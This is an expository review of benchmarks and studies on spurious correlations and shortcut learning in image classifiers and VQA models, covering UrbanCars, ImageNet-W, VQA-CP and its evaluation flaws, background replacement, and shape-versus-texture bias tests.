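Worst-group accuracy could improve even as a model becomes more sensitive to one of the biases. When Group DRO had only background labels, its accuracy on images with both an unusual background and an unusual object rose from 28.4% to 39.5%, but its drop for an unusual object more than doubled. Li and colleagues therefore report the three drops separately.

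Using labels for both features reduced all three drops, but overall accuracy fell to 71.1%. Subsampling with background labels alone can keep 10% of the images, because images with the rarer background make up 5% of each class. Subsampling with both labels keeps only 1%, because the smallest group is 0.25% of its class. A third independent bias of the same strength would reduce this to 0.1%. The problem that Shrestha and colleagues found with many groups already appears with two biases.

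JTT guesses the groups, and which examples it treats as the minority depends on when its first training run stops. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the standard network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, these percentages were about equal. JTT with one epoch reduced the drop for an unusual background to 8.1 points but raised the drop for an unusual object to 13.3. Two epochs had the opposite effect, with drops of 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object. LfF, another method that guesses the groups, did very well on Biased MNIST, but here it also relied more on the object than standard training did.

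Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, had drops of only 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It doesn't need labels for individual images, but its users must know the types of bias. For UrbanCars, it trains on altered images with backgrounds and objects swapped between the two classes, which is close to what the test does. The result is encouraging for someone who already knows the biases, but it is little evidence that the method would help someone who doesn't.

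### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a bias in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many of the training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the validation images of cartons do. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified 48% of the validation images of cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images.

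ImageNet-W tests for reliance on the watermark by adding a transparent one to every ImageNet validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by 26.7. One of these models, CLIP, learns to match images with captions from hundreds of millions of web pages. Two of its versions lost less than five points overall but still gained 12 points on cartons, perhaps because carton pictures on the web often have watermarks too.

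The rise in accuracy on cartons is better evidence that the networks associate watermarks with cartons, because a watermark that only obscured the image would have lowered that accuracy too. The overall fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because covering part of an object can cause errors even in a network that has never made this association. For ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 26.7 points while the average predicted probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the newly misclassified images probably received other labels.

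Li and colleagues used real photographs to test whether reducing reliance on one bias increased reliance on another, as it had in UrbanCars. The three biases were watermarks, textures and backgrounds. Training on images with altered textures reduced the drop on a texture test from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the watermark's carton gain rose from 30 to 36 points. Training on images with altered backgrounds slightly reduced the drop on a background test, from 5.2 to 4.7 points, and also raised the carton gain to 36.

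This is much weaker evidence than UrbanCars provides. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the increase from 30 to 36 points amounts to three images of cartons. With altered backgrounds, the overall drop from the watermark shrank slightly, from 25.4 to 25.0. Some of the other increases that Li and colleagues count as "amplified" shortcuts range from a few hundredths to a few tenths of a point, and their main tables don't show variation between runs. ImageNet-W shows that unplanned shortcuts exist in a dataset that thousands of researchers have used, but the claim that removing one shortcut strengthens another depends mainly on the synthetic images in UrbanCars.

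### Several types of shift at once

UrbanCars has two biases of the same type, but a deployed model may encounter different types together, such as a spurious correlation and attribute values that were rare or absent in training. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied such combinations in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, using datasets with several labels per image.

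One of the datasets, dSprites, contains simple shapes that vary in colour, background colour and size, and the label is the shape. In a spurious correlation, almost all the training squares are red, the ellipses yellow and the hearts blue. In an attribute imbalance, one colour might be rare in training, and with an unseen attribute, a colour might be missing altogether. A combined shift applies different types of shift to different attributes. For example, shape might correlate with colour while no training image has a purple background. The test set always contains every combination of attributes equally often.

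With three attributes, each of the three basic shifts can occur in three ways, and each of the four combinations of shifts can occur in six. That makes 33 training sets for each of five datasets, or 165 in all. Three collections with natural shifts (camera-trap photographs, satellite images and tissue slides) brought the total to 168 pairs of training and test data. Jeon and colleagues tested 26 algorithms and trained more than 100,000 models.

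Accuracy generally fell as they added more types of shift, but a spurious correlation alone was harder than the other two shifts combined, and adding either of them to it made almost no difference. To compare the types fairly, they needed training sets of equal size, so this result relies mainly on dSprites and CelebA. They chart the result without giving the exact differences.

Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others. This doesn't rule out the trade-off that Li and colleagues found in UrbanCars, because Jeon and colleagues deliberately gave each attribute a different type of shift. Their training sets therefore never had two spurious correlations at once, and a network that stopped using colour had no second planted correlation to use instead.

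The table gives average accuracies for standard training and three kinds of alternative, starting either from random parameters or from a model pretrained on ImageNet. The debiasing row averages three methods designed to handle spurious correlations. The augmentation row averages four versions of training on randomly altered images, such as cropped, rotated or recoloured ones.

| Method | Controlled data, from scratch | Controlled data, pretrained | Natural shifts, from scratch | Natural shifts, pretrained |
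|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (ResNet-18) | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| Debiasing methods | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation does best overall on both synthetic and real data. For the natural shifts, this holds only with pretraining; when models were trained from scratch, all four versions of augmentation did worse than standard training. On the controlled data, pretraining added 19 points to standard training, more than any alternative method did. Some of the gain from augmentation may come from recolouring, because colours are the planted attributes in many of these training sets.

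The controlled training sets were very small, with 49 to 1,600 images each. In those with a spurious correlation, 1% of the images were counterexamples, which is a single image in a set of 65. A network trained on so little data may perform poorly because of the shift or because it has barely learned the task, and the average accuracies don't distinguish between these causes. One test set had only 80 images, so each image accounted for 1.25 percentage points of accuracy. The study's impressive size comes from the number of combinations it tested, not the amount of data behind each one.

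### What synthetic images gain and lose

These experiments depend on control over the data. Li and colleagues could test what happens when only the object is unusual because they had added the cows and fire hydrants to the images themselves. Jeon and colleagues explain that real photographs are harder to control. Someone might select pictures of older women and younger men to create a correlation between age and gender, but the pictures could also differ in skin tone or anything else the labels don't record.

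Planted biases may behave differently from natural ones. Li and colleagues call the biases in earlier digit datasets unrealistic, and they built UrbanCars from photographs of cars, backgrounds and objects. But they pasted these together, always with the extra object on the right, and made the two correlations independent. In real photographs, a cow usually appears in a field. This makes the effects of background and object harder for an evaluator to separate, and a network that uses one may gain little from the other. The size of the trade-off in UrbanCars may therefore not carry over to ordinary photographs, even if the trade-off itself does.

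Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* that Waterbirds and CelebA are too simple because each has two classes and one spurious feature that is easy to learn. They say the same of Li and colleagues' synthetic data, although UrbanCars has two spurious features.

Joshi and colleagues' stronger objection is that most studies of Waterbirds start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. They repeated the experiments with and without pretraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

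| Method on Waterbirds | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65.7% | 12.8% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 50.7% |
| Balancing the groups in every batch | 88.1% | 50.6% |
| DFR | 90.6% | 50.8% |

With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. When the network was trained from scratch, the mitigation methods could stop it from following the background but couldn't teach it to recognise the birds. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images and how hard the birds are to recognise. High scores on Waterbirds are therefore evidence that a method can help a network use features it already has, but not that the method can help it learn the intended feature. This limitation matters in fields where no suitable pretrained network exists.

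Joshi and colleagues released two datasets to address these problems, along with SpuCo, a software package for comparing methods. SpuCoMNIST is synthetic and lets an evaluator vary how easy the spurious feature is to learn. The task is to sort digits into five classes, and 99.5% of the images in each class have a patch of that class's colour behind the digit. A larger patch is easier to learn. The table again gives worst-group accuracy.

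| Size of the coloured patch | Standard training | Group DRO | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.0% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Medium | 66.0% | 90.4% | 65.0% |
| Small | 97.0% | 96.6% | 94.8% |

The correlation is equally strong in every row, yet standard training goes from failing completely to having almost no problem. JTT looks as good as Group DRO with a large patch but gives no benefit with a medium one, where its results also vary widely between runs. A benchmark with only the large patch would not have shown this difference. When the colour is harder to learn, a network early in training makes mistakes on majority images too, so its mistakes are no longer a good guide to the minority.

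SpuCoMNIST can also include wrong labels. Mislabelling 0.1% of the images reduced Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 56.9%. The minority groups are tiny, so if their images are spread evenly over the other colours, and the wrong labels over the other classes, about one image in six in each minority group is mislabelled. Group DRO gives these groups extra weight, so it also gives extra weight to their errors. Evaluators can't vary the share of wrong labels in Waterbirds or CelebA.

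The other dataset, SpuCoAnimals, uses real ImageNet photographs of four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Birds appear on their matching background, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors 20 times as often as the reverse. The dataset has more than 40,000 training images, enough to train a model from scratch. Standard training reached 9.5% accuracy on the worst group, JTT 11.8%, Group DRO 36.7% and DFR 42.6%. Balancing the groups and augmenting the images gave the best result, 49.1%, which is well below the 85% that several methods exceed on Waterbirds with pretraining.

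The photographs are more realistic, but some of their group labels may be wrong, because Joshi and colleagues used CLIP to label each picture's background by matching it to short descriptions such as "lake background" or "couch background". The two correlations also apply to different animals. Bird pictures test reliance on land and water, and dog pictures test reliance on indoor and outdoor scenes, so no picture contains two planted cues that both point to the wrong class, as the UrbanCars picture of a sedan beside a cow on a forest road does.

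## Re-splitting a dataset so that the test answers differ

Researchers can also change the link between a spurious feature and the label without making new images, by choosing which examples from an existing dataset go into training and which into the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) did this for visual question answering, where the spurious feature is the wording of the question.

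The original dataset, VQA v2, is a large collection of everyday photographs with questions that people wrote and answered. Networks usually treat the task as classification, choosing from a fixed list of a thousand or more answers. As in GQA, many questions have a usual answer, which is often clear from their first few words. For example, the answer is often "2" when a question begins with "how many" and "tennis" when it begins with "what sport". A network that saw only the questions still got 43.0% right on VQA v2.

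### How VQA-CP works

Agrawal and colleagues merged the training and validation questions of VQA v2, then grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but to different groups if the dog is black and the plate is white. The researchers put each whole group into either the training set or the test set.

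To assign the groups, they put one in the test set, then added to the training set the unassigned group that covered most of the words it still lacked. They repeated this until the test set had about a third of the data, and left the rest for training. The result is VQA-CP v2 (CP stands for "changing priors"), with about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The training questions contain 99% of the content words in the test questions, so unfamiliar words can't explain many of the errors.

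This shift is harsher than the one in Waterbirds, where the training set at least includes 56 waterbirds on land. In VQA-CP, if the questions of one type with the answer "white" are in the training set, the test set has none of them. A few of the missing answers remain, because about ten people answered each question and they didn't always agree.

Agrawal and colleagues reasoned that a network using the photograph should recognise a black dog even if "white" was the usual answer in training. They didn't change the mix of photographs, so new kinds of scenery shouldn't cause failures. They trained and tested several existing models on each dataset.

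| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Network that sees only the question | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (winner of a 2016 VQA competition) | 59.7% | 36.3% |

Every model lost more than 20 points. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for systems that handle both images and text, argues that such drops directly reveal shortcut learning, because only the pairing of questions and answers has changed. That is mostly fair, although the models also had to give answers they had rarely seen with that type of question.

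The reverse inference, that a higher score means less reliance on bias, is much weaker. On yes/no questions, the 2016 winner scored 41.0% on VQA-CP, where random guessing would score about 50%. A method could therefore raise the score by about nine points just by making the network's yes/no answers random. It could raise it further by making the network give the answer that was rare in training.

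### Three flaws in how researchers used it

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, examined the methods published for VQA-CP. Most relied on knowing how Agrawal and colleagues had built the split. For each type of question, the distribution of answers in the test set is roughly the inverse of the one in training, so answers that are common in training are rare in the test. Some methods discouraged the network from giving whatever answer the question alone suggested. One used the question-type annotations that had determined the split. A bias in the photographs or in the mood of the question would have required a different method.

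The second flaw was in how researchers tuned their methods. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and for almost all the published methods they used the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. This can exploit the reversal unintentionally, because the settings that favour rare answers get the best scores.

The third flaw is in how researchers checked that a method still works on ordinary data. They usually trained a second copy of the network on VQA v2 and reported its accuracy there. They could not fairly test the first copy on VQA v2's validation questions, since many of them are in VQA-CP's training set. But VQA v2 pairs each question with two photographs that call for different answers, which makes "yes" and "no" about equally common. Reversing such a balanced distribution changes little, so if a method works by reversing the training distribution, the second copy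 can behave quite differently from the first.

### Guessing the reverse

Teney and colleagues built some deliberately useless methods to show how much these flaws could inflate a score. The simplest one ignores the photograph and everything in the question after its opening words. It counts how often each answer a occurs with question type t in training, n(t, a), and then guesses at random with probability

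q(a | t) = (1 / n(t, a)) / Σ_b (1 / n(t, b))

where the sum runs over all the answers b that occur often enough with that type. Suppose a type has 900 "no" answers and 100 "yes" answers in training. The guesser will say "yes" 90% of the time. If 90% of the test answers are "yes", it will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. With 500 of each answer in training, the same formula gives a coin toss.

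Another method takes a standard VQA network and forbids the answer to which it gives the highest score. A third, the random-image regulariser, is closer to the published methods. It shows the network each training question twice, once with the right photograph v and once with a photograph ṽ taken from another question, and minimises

L(q, v, a) + λ · p(a | q, ṽ)

Here L is the ordinary training error, p is the probability the network assigns to the original answer when it is given the wrong photograph, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A small penalty discourages the network from answering without visual evidence, but a large one trains it to avoid the usual answer, even though an unrelated photograph is no reason to prefer a different one.

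The table lists these methods alongside the best published scores from Teney and colleagues' comparison. The in-distribution column uses 8,000 questions held out from VQA-CP's training set, and the last column shows accuracy on VQA v2 after retraining.

| Method | Yes/no, shifted test | Number, shifted test | Other, shifted test | Overall, shifted test | In-distribution, same training | VQA v2, after retraining |
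|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published score in each column | 72.78% | 31.12% | 47.24% | 52.01% | – | – |
| Random guesses from the training distribution | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% | 10.44% | 37.62% | 31.98% |
| Random guesses from the inverted distribution | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% | 24.35% | 27.52% |
| Standard network | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 38.82% | 64.73% | 59.93% |
| Standard network, top answer forbidden | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 40.61% | 30.90% | 31.84% |
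| Random-image regulariser, λ = 5 | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% | 51.15% | 59.28% | 59.22% |
| Random-image regulariser, λ = 12 | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 55.37% | 54.24% | 57.24% |

Random guessing from the inverted distribution beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. It failed completely on the other questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work. The regulariser with λ = 12 beat the best published overall score by more than three points.

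These scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no questions, 15% ask for a number and 56% are of other kinds. With λ = 12, the regulariser gained 16.6 points over the standard network, all but about 0.1 of them from yes/no and number questions. Teney and colleagues point out that a simple classifier can identify the kind of answer a question needs with more than 99% accuracy. A system could therefore guess in reverse on the yes/no and number questions and use the standard network for the rest. By the same arithmetic, it would score about 56%, higher than anything in the table, while ignoring the photograph for 44% of the questions.

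Tuning λ on the test set for overall accuracy favours the version that reverses more. The stronger penalty wins overall, but the weaker one does better on the other questions, where guessing doesn't help. Teney and colleagues also trained and tested the regulariser on the other questions alone. At its best setting, it raised accuracy on the shifted test from 45.96% to 47.95%, while in-distribution accuracy fell from 59.14% to 56.89%. This looks like a real but small improvement in robustness, with a similar loss of accuracy on in-distribution questions.

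### How retraining hides the cost

With λ = 12, the regulariser lowered in-distribution accuracy by 10.5 points, from 64.73% to 54.24%. After retraining on VQA v2, accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, from 59.93% to 57.24%. With λ = 5, the two falls were 5.5 and 0.7 points. Someone who saw only the VQA v2 results would think the method barely lowered in-distribution accuracy.

The cause is easier to see with the random guesser. Inverting the distribution lowered its in-distribution accuracy on yes/no questions from 70.10% to 55.36%. On VQA v2, where the two answers are more evenly balanced, the same change lowered it only from 65.55% to 64.11%. Some defects are still visible after retraining, though. The network that was not allowed to give its top answer scored 31.84% on VQA v2, little better than its 30.90% on the held-out VQA-CP questions.

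A network that stops relying on the usual answer to a question may lose some in-distribution accuracy even if it makes more use of the image, because the usual answer is often right on ordinary data. A method that reverses the answers also loses in-distribution accuracy, so the fall alone doesn't show which has happened. Reversal is the more likely explanation when the fall is large and the method gains only on yes/no and number questions.

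### Looking at the wrong part of the picture

Some methods for VQA-CP were designed to make networks use the relevant part of the image. HINT used maps of where people looked when answering a question, and trained the network so that those regions had the most influence on its answer. SCR used people's written explanations to identify important regions, then penalised the network if the correct answer depended more on other regions. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP by eight to ten points, and their designers attributed the gains to better visual grounding, meaning that the answers depended more on the right parts of the image.

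Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this explanation in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, a year before their comparison on Biased MNIST. They retrained both methods with cues that pointed to irrelevant regions and with cues chosen at random. The table gives accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set, averaged over five runs.

| Regions that the network had to favour | HINT | SCR |
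|---|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Regions that people found relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, redrawn every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Results with relevant, irrelevant and random cues differed by at most 0.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. HINT with relevant cues agreed with its other versions in this way on about 90% of the test questions, compared with 84% for the standard network.

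Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan concluded that HINT and SCR worked by making the networks fit the training data less closely, which helped them rely less on the usual answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR. On VQA v2, where the usual answers stay the same, both methods lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The researchers also tested a penalty that pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, and no information about image regions, the network reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP.

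The gains by answer type fit this account. HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 42.5% to 67.3%, according to the scores that Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) collected for *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*. It lowered accuracy on number questions by more than a percentage point and raised it on all other questions by less than one.

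The human cues had some effect on which image regions influenced the network's answers. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones. With human cues, 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's were properly grounded, both higher than with irrelevant or random cues. But the better grounding had no visible effect on accuracy.

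Teney and colleagues, whose team included all three of these researchers, raised another possible explanation. People had supplied cues for only some of the training questions, and the answers to those questions were distributed more like the test answers. Extra training on those questions could therefore help regardless of what the cues pointed to. This might account for part of the gain in every row with cues, but not for the success of the penalty that used no cues.

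These controls show that HINT and SCR didn't achieve their scores in the way their designers claimed, but they don't show that visual grounding is useless. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the experiments had a more basic problem. VQA networks often receive a list of features from an object detector, and if the detector has missed the relevant object, no cue can direct the network to it. When Reich and Schultz corrected the training and test conditions for this, they found that grounding methods could be much more effective.

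### Repairs

Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP useful if researchers changed how they used it. The most important change is to score the same trained model on both the shifted test set and 8,000 random questions held out from the training data. This matters because the in-distribution scores in the table above clearly show both inverted guessing and the accuracy lost to the regulariser.

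They also recommended focusing on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. The overall score can rise while accuracy on these questions stays the same, as happened with λ = 12. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan added that researchers should report training accuracy, since a network that had really learned to use the photographs shouldn't need to do much worse on its training questions.

With either change, the dataset still tests only one bias at one strength. For future benchmarks, Teney and colleagues proposed several splits, ranging from no shift to an extreme one and covering different spurious features. A method that reverses the training answers would do well on the extreme split but badly on the one with no shift. With only a single, nearly inverted split, the method that reverses them most can look the most robust.

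### Successors to VQA-CP

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, looked for shortcuts in the VQA v2 training set without changing the data. They used an object detector to label the objects in each photograph, then searched for words and objects that together predicted an answer. For example, of the 667 training examples where the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket, 98% have the answer "tennis". They found about 1.12 million such rules, and around 90% combined words with objects, which VQA-CP's question types can't capture.

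Dancette and colleagues' test, VQA-CE, uses validation questions for which the rules give the wrong answer. One question asks what sport people could play on the field in the background of a photograph that also shows a racket, and the answer is soccer. Researchers can test any network trained on VQA v2 this way without retraining it, and compare its accuracy on these counterexamples with its accuracy on the whole validation set. Dancette and colleagues found that most bias-reduction methods lowered overall accuracy without significantly improving accuracy on the counterexamples.

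Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, designed VQA-VS to address all three flaws that Teney and colleagues had found. They split VQA v2 at random into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing, so the validation set contains no information about the shifts. They then extracted nine shifted test sets from the test portion. For each one, they grouped the questions by a possible shortcut, such as the opening words, a keyword, an object in the photograph or a combination of these. Where some answers in a group were much more common than others, they kept the questions with the rarer answers.

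The same trained network is tested on all nine shifted sets and on the ordinary test set. A method that favours rare answers could still do well on the shifted sets, but its losses on common answers would lower its ordinary score. Si and colleagues tested LMH, which scored 52.01% in the table of VQA-CP results, and found that it beat the standard network on only a few of the nine shifted sets. GQA-OOD, which Shrestha and colleagues used in their later comparison, also tests on rare answers but groups questions only by type.

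### VQA-CP in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use VQA-CP, often in the way that Teney and colleagues criticised. Li, Qiu and colleagues call VQA-CP v2 and its older version the main benchmarks for studying bias in VQA models. Their own method scored 60.23% on VQA-CP v2. It scored 63.93% in a separate experiment on VQA v2, which they use as evidence that reducing bias didn't harm ordinary performance. The random-image regulariser's results show why this evidence is weak. Li, Qiu and colleagues even list that regulariser as a competing method, with a score of 55.37%, although Teney and colleagues built it to demonstrate the problem.

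Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, also report separate results on VQA v2, but they are more open about the drop in accuracy there and complain that many papers avoid showing it. Two of the three 2025 methods in their comparison have no VQA v2 score. Their own method raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.77% to 61.94%, but it scored 58.05% on VQA v2, compared with 63.48% for the standard network.

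Zhao and Jiang's method gained 46.5 points on VQA-CP's yes/no questions, 40.4 on number questions and 4.4 on the others. With the test proportions given above, nearly 90% of the overall gain came from yes/no and number questions. Zhao and Jiang suggest that the answer "2" is so common in the training set that it distorts how the network represents quantities, and that reducing this bias should help it count. That is plausible, but their method scored 52.63% on number questions, and reversed guessing scored 49.30% without counting anything.

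When Zhao and Jiang applied their method to LXMERT, a network pretrained on images and text, accuracy on the other questions rose by 14.6 points. Reversed guessing can't explain a gain that large on these questions. But pretraining adds a different uncertainty, because VQA-CP is re-sorted public data and a pretrained network may already have seen some of its test questions.

Researchers have begun to evaluate newer vision-language models with tests that don't depend on a particular training split. *VTK-Bench* (2026) describes two of them. VLind-Bench first checks whether a model has the relevant common-sense knowledge and can perceive what is in the image, so that a failure of either is less likely to be mistaken for reliance on language. ViLP uses unusual combinations of question, image and answer, and puts distracting facts in the question to test whether the model follows the text or the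 picture.

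## Changing one cue at a time in images and text

Most of the tests so far compare a model's accuracy on one set of examples with its accuracy on another. If a model does worse on questions with rare answers, it may be using a shortcut, or those questions may be harder. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by editing a single example to change only one cue. If the prediction changes too, the edit caused it. Li and colleagues did this by adding a watermark to ImageNet photographs.

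Editing one cue at a time can identify which cue changed a particular decision, whereas a re-weighted or re-split test set gives only an average over examples that may differ in other ways. But an edit rarely changes only the intended cue. Cutting a dog out of a photograph leaves rough edges, and replacing its fur also changes its colour.

### Replacing the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. To build their dataset, ImageNet-9, they sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects, vehicles and fish, and separated the object in each photograph from its background.

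They first removed the objects, either by blacking them out or by covering them with strips of the surrounding background. Networks trained on these pictures classified about 40 to 50% of them correctly, and a similar share of unedited photographs, compared with 11% for random guessing. The backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about the class, but a network trained on unedited photographs may not use it.

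To find out whether it does, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a new background. In one version, called Mixed-Same, the background came from another picture of the same class, so a dog might move from one dog picture's garden to another's sofa. In the other version, Mixed-Rand, it came from a randomly chosen class. Their measure is the difference in accuracy:

BG-gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

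Both versions have pasted objects with rough edges, so the subtraction should remove most of the effect of the pasting. The gap was 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for five trained only on photographs of the nine classes.

The five ImageNet networks scored between 91.0% and 96.8% on unedited photographs. Their accuracy fell by 11 to 21 points on the control, Mixed-Same, which moves each object to another background of the same class. Without this control, an evaluator would have compared the unedited photographs with Mixed-Rand, found drops of 19 to 35 points and attributed them all to misleading backgrounds. For every network, more than half of that drop had already occurred on Mixed-Same, where the background still matched the class.

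Xiao and colleagues also estimate that networks trained on the unedited images need the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. This figure is less reliable than the BG-gap. It is the share of images that a network classifies correctly when they are unedited but incorrectly in Mixed-Rand, so it includes errors that the pasting caused.

Deliberately choosing the background could make the network misclassify 87.5% of the objects. For each of these objects, at least one background from a large pool made the network predict the background's class, so this figure is a worst case. The most effective single insect background made a network misclassify 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

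Training on Mixed-Rand images reduced dependence on the background. It raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy somewhat on unedited photographs. Even without such training, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to depend less on the background. As ImageNet accuracy rose across networks, so did accuracy on backgrounds alone, but accuracy on pictures with mismatched backgrounds rose faster. A network can therefore get better at using backgrounds while being less easily misled by them.

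Removing an object can also create a new cue. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against plain black, so it never saw a real background. It still correctly classified about 23% of pictures with the object cut out, twice the rate expected from guessing. They suggest that the size of the hole indicated the size of the missing object, which helps predict the class.

A plain background isn't neutral either, because few training photographs show animals against solid black. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes a sensible precaution, which is to show each cut-out object on black, white and random noise with more coarse variation than fine. If a network fails on only one of the three, the likely cause is that background rather than the loss of context.

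### A cat with an elephant's skin

Background replacement tests a cue outside the object, while *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested two cues of the object itself, its shape and surface texture. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers at the time.

They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the colours and surface patterns of another. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories, they made 1,280 images in which shape and texture belonged to different categories, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so the networks could recognise each cue before the two were combined.

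ResNet-50 labelled the original cat "tabby cat" with 71.1% probability and a patch of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. For the combination, its top answer was "Indian elephant", with 63.9%. The overall measure is the share of shape answers among all answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

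Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%. The preference for texture therefore came from the training data and not from the architecture alone. The retrained network correctly classified only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. A network trained on both kinds of image, and then on ordinary ones alone, reached 76.7%.

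The formula leaves out every image for which the answer matches neither cue. In a footnote, Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, show that networks with very different accuracy can therefore have the same shape bias. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gets the shape right on 80% and the texture on 20%, although the second recognises each cue ten times as often.

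The result also depends on which answers the evaluator allows. Kim and colleagues tested many ImageNet-trained CNNs on the 1,280 images. When the networks could give any answer, they identified the shape in 4% of images on average and the texture in 21%. When the researchers counted only the highest-scoring answer from a small set of candidates, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% with any answer allowed and 40% with the restricted set.

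### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the images as well as the formula. Style transfer covers the background with the new texture, so the texture takes up much more of the picture than the object does. The texture also brings colours and pieces of shape, such as the outlines of small clocks. In the human experiment, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

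Burgert and colleagues therefore removed cues without adding conflicting ones. They used 800 ImageNet pictures from the same 16 categories and made four edited versions of each. They cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes such as ears and wheels. They reduced the texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed the colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

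The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept after each edit. The human figures come from 20 people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
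| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept about four fifths of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but little more than a quarter when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With better training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was disrupted. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, came closest to people.

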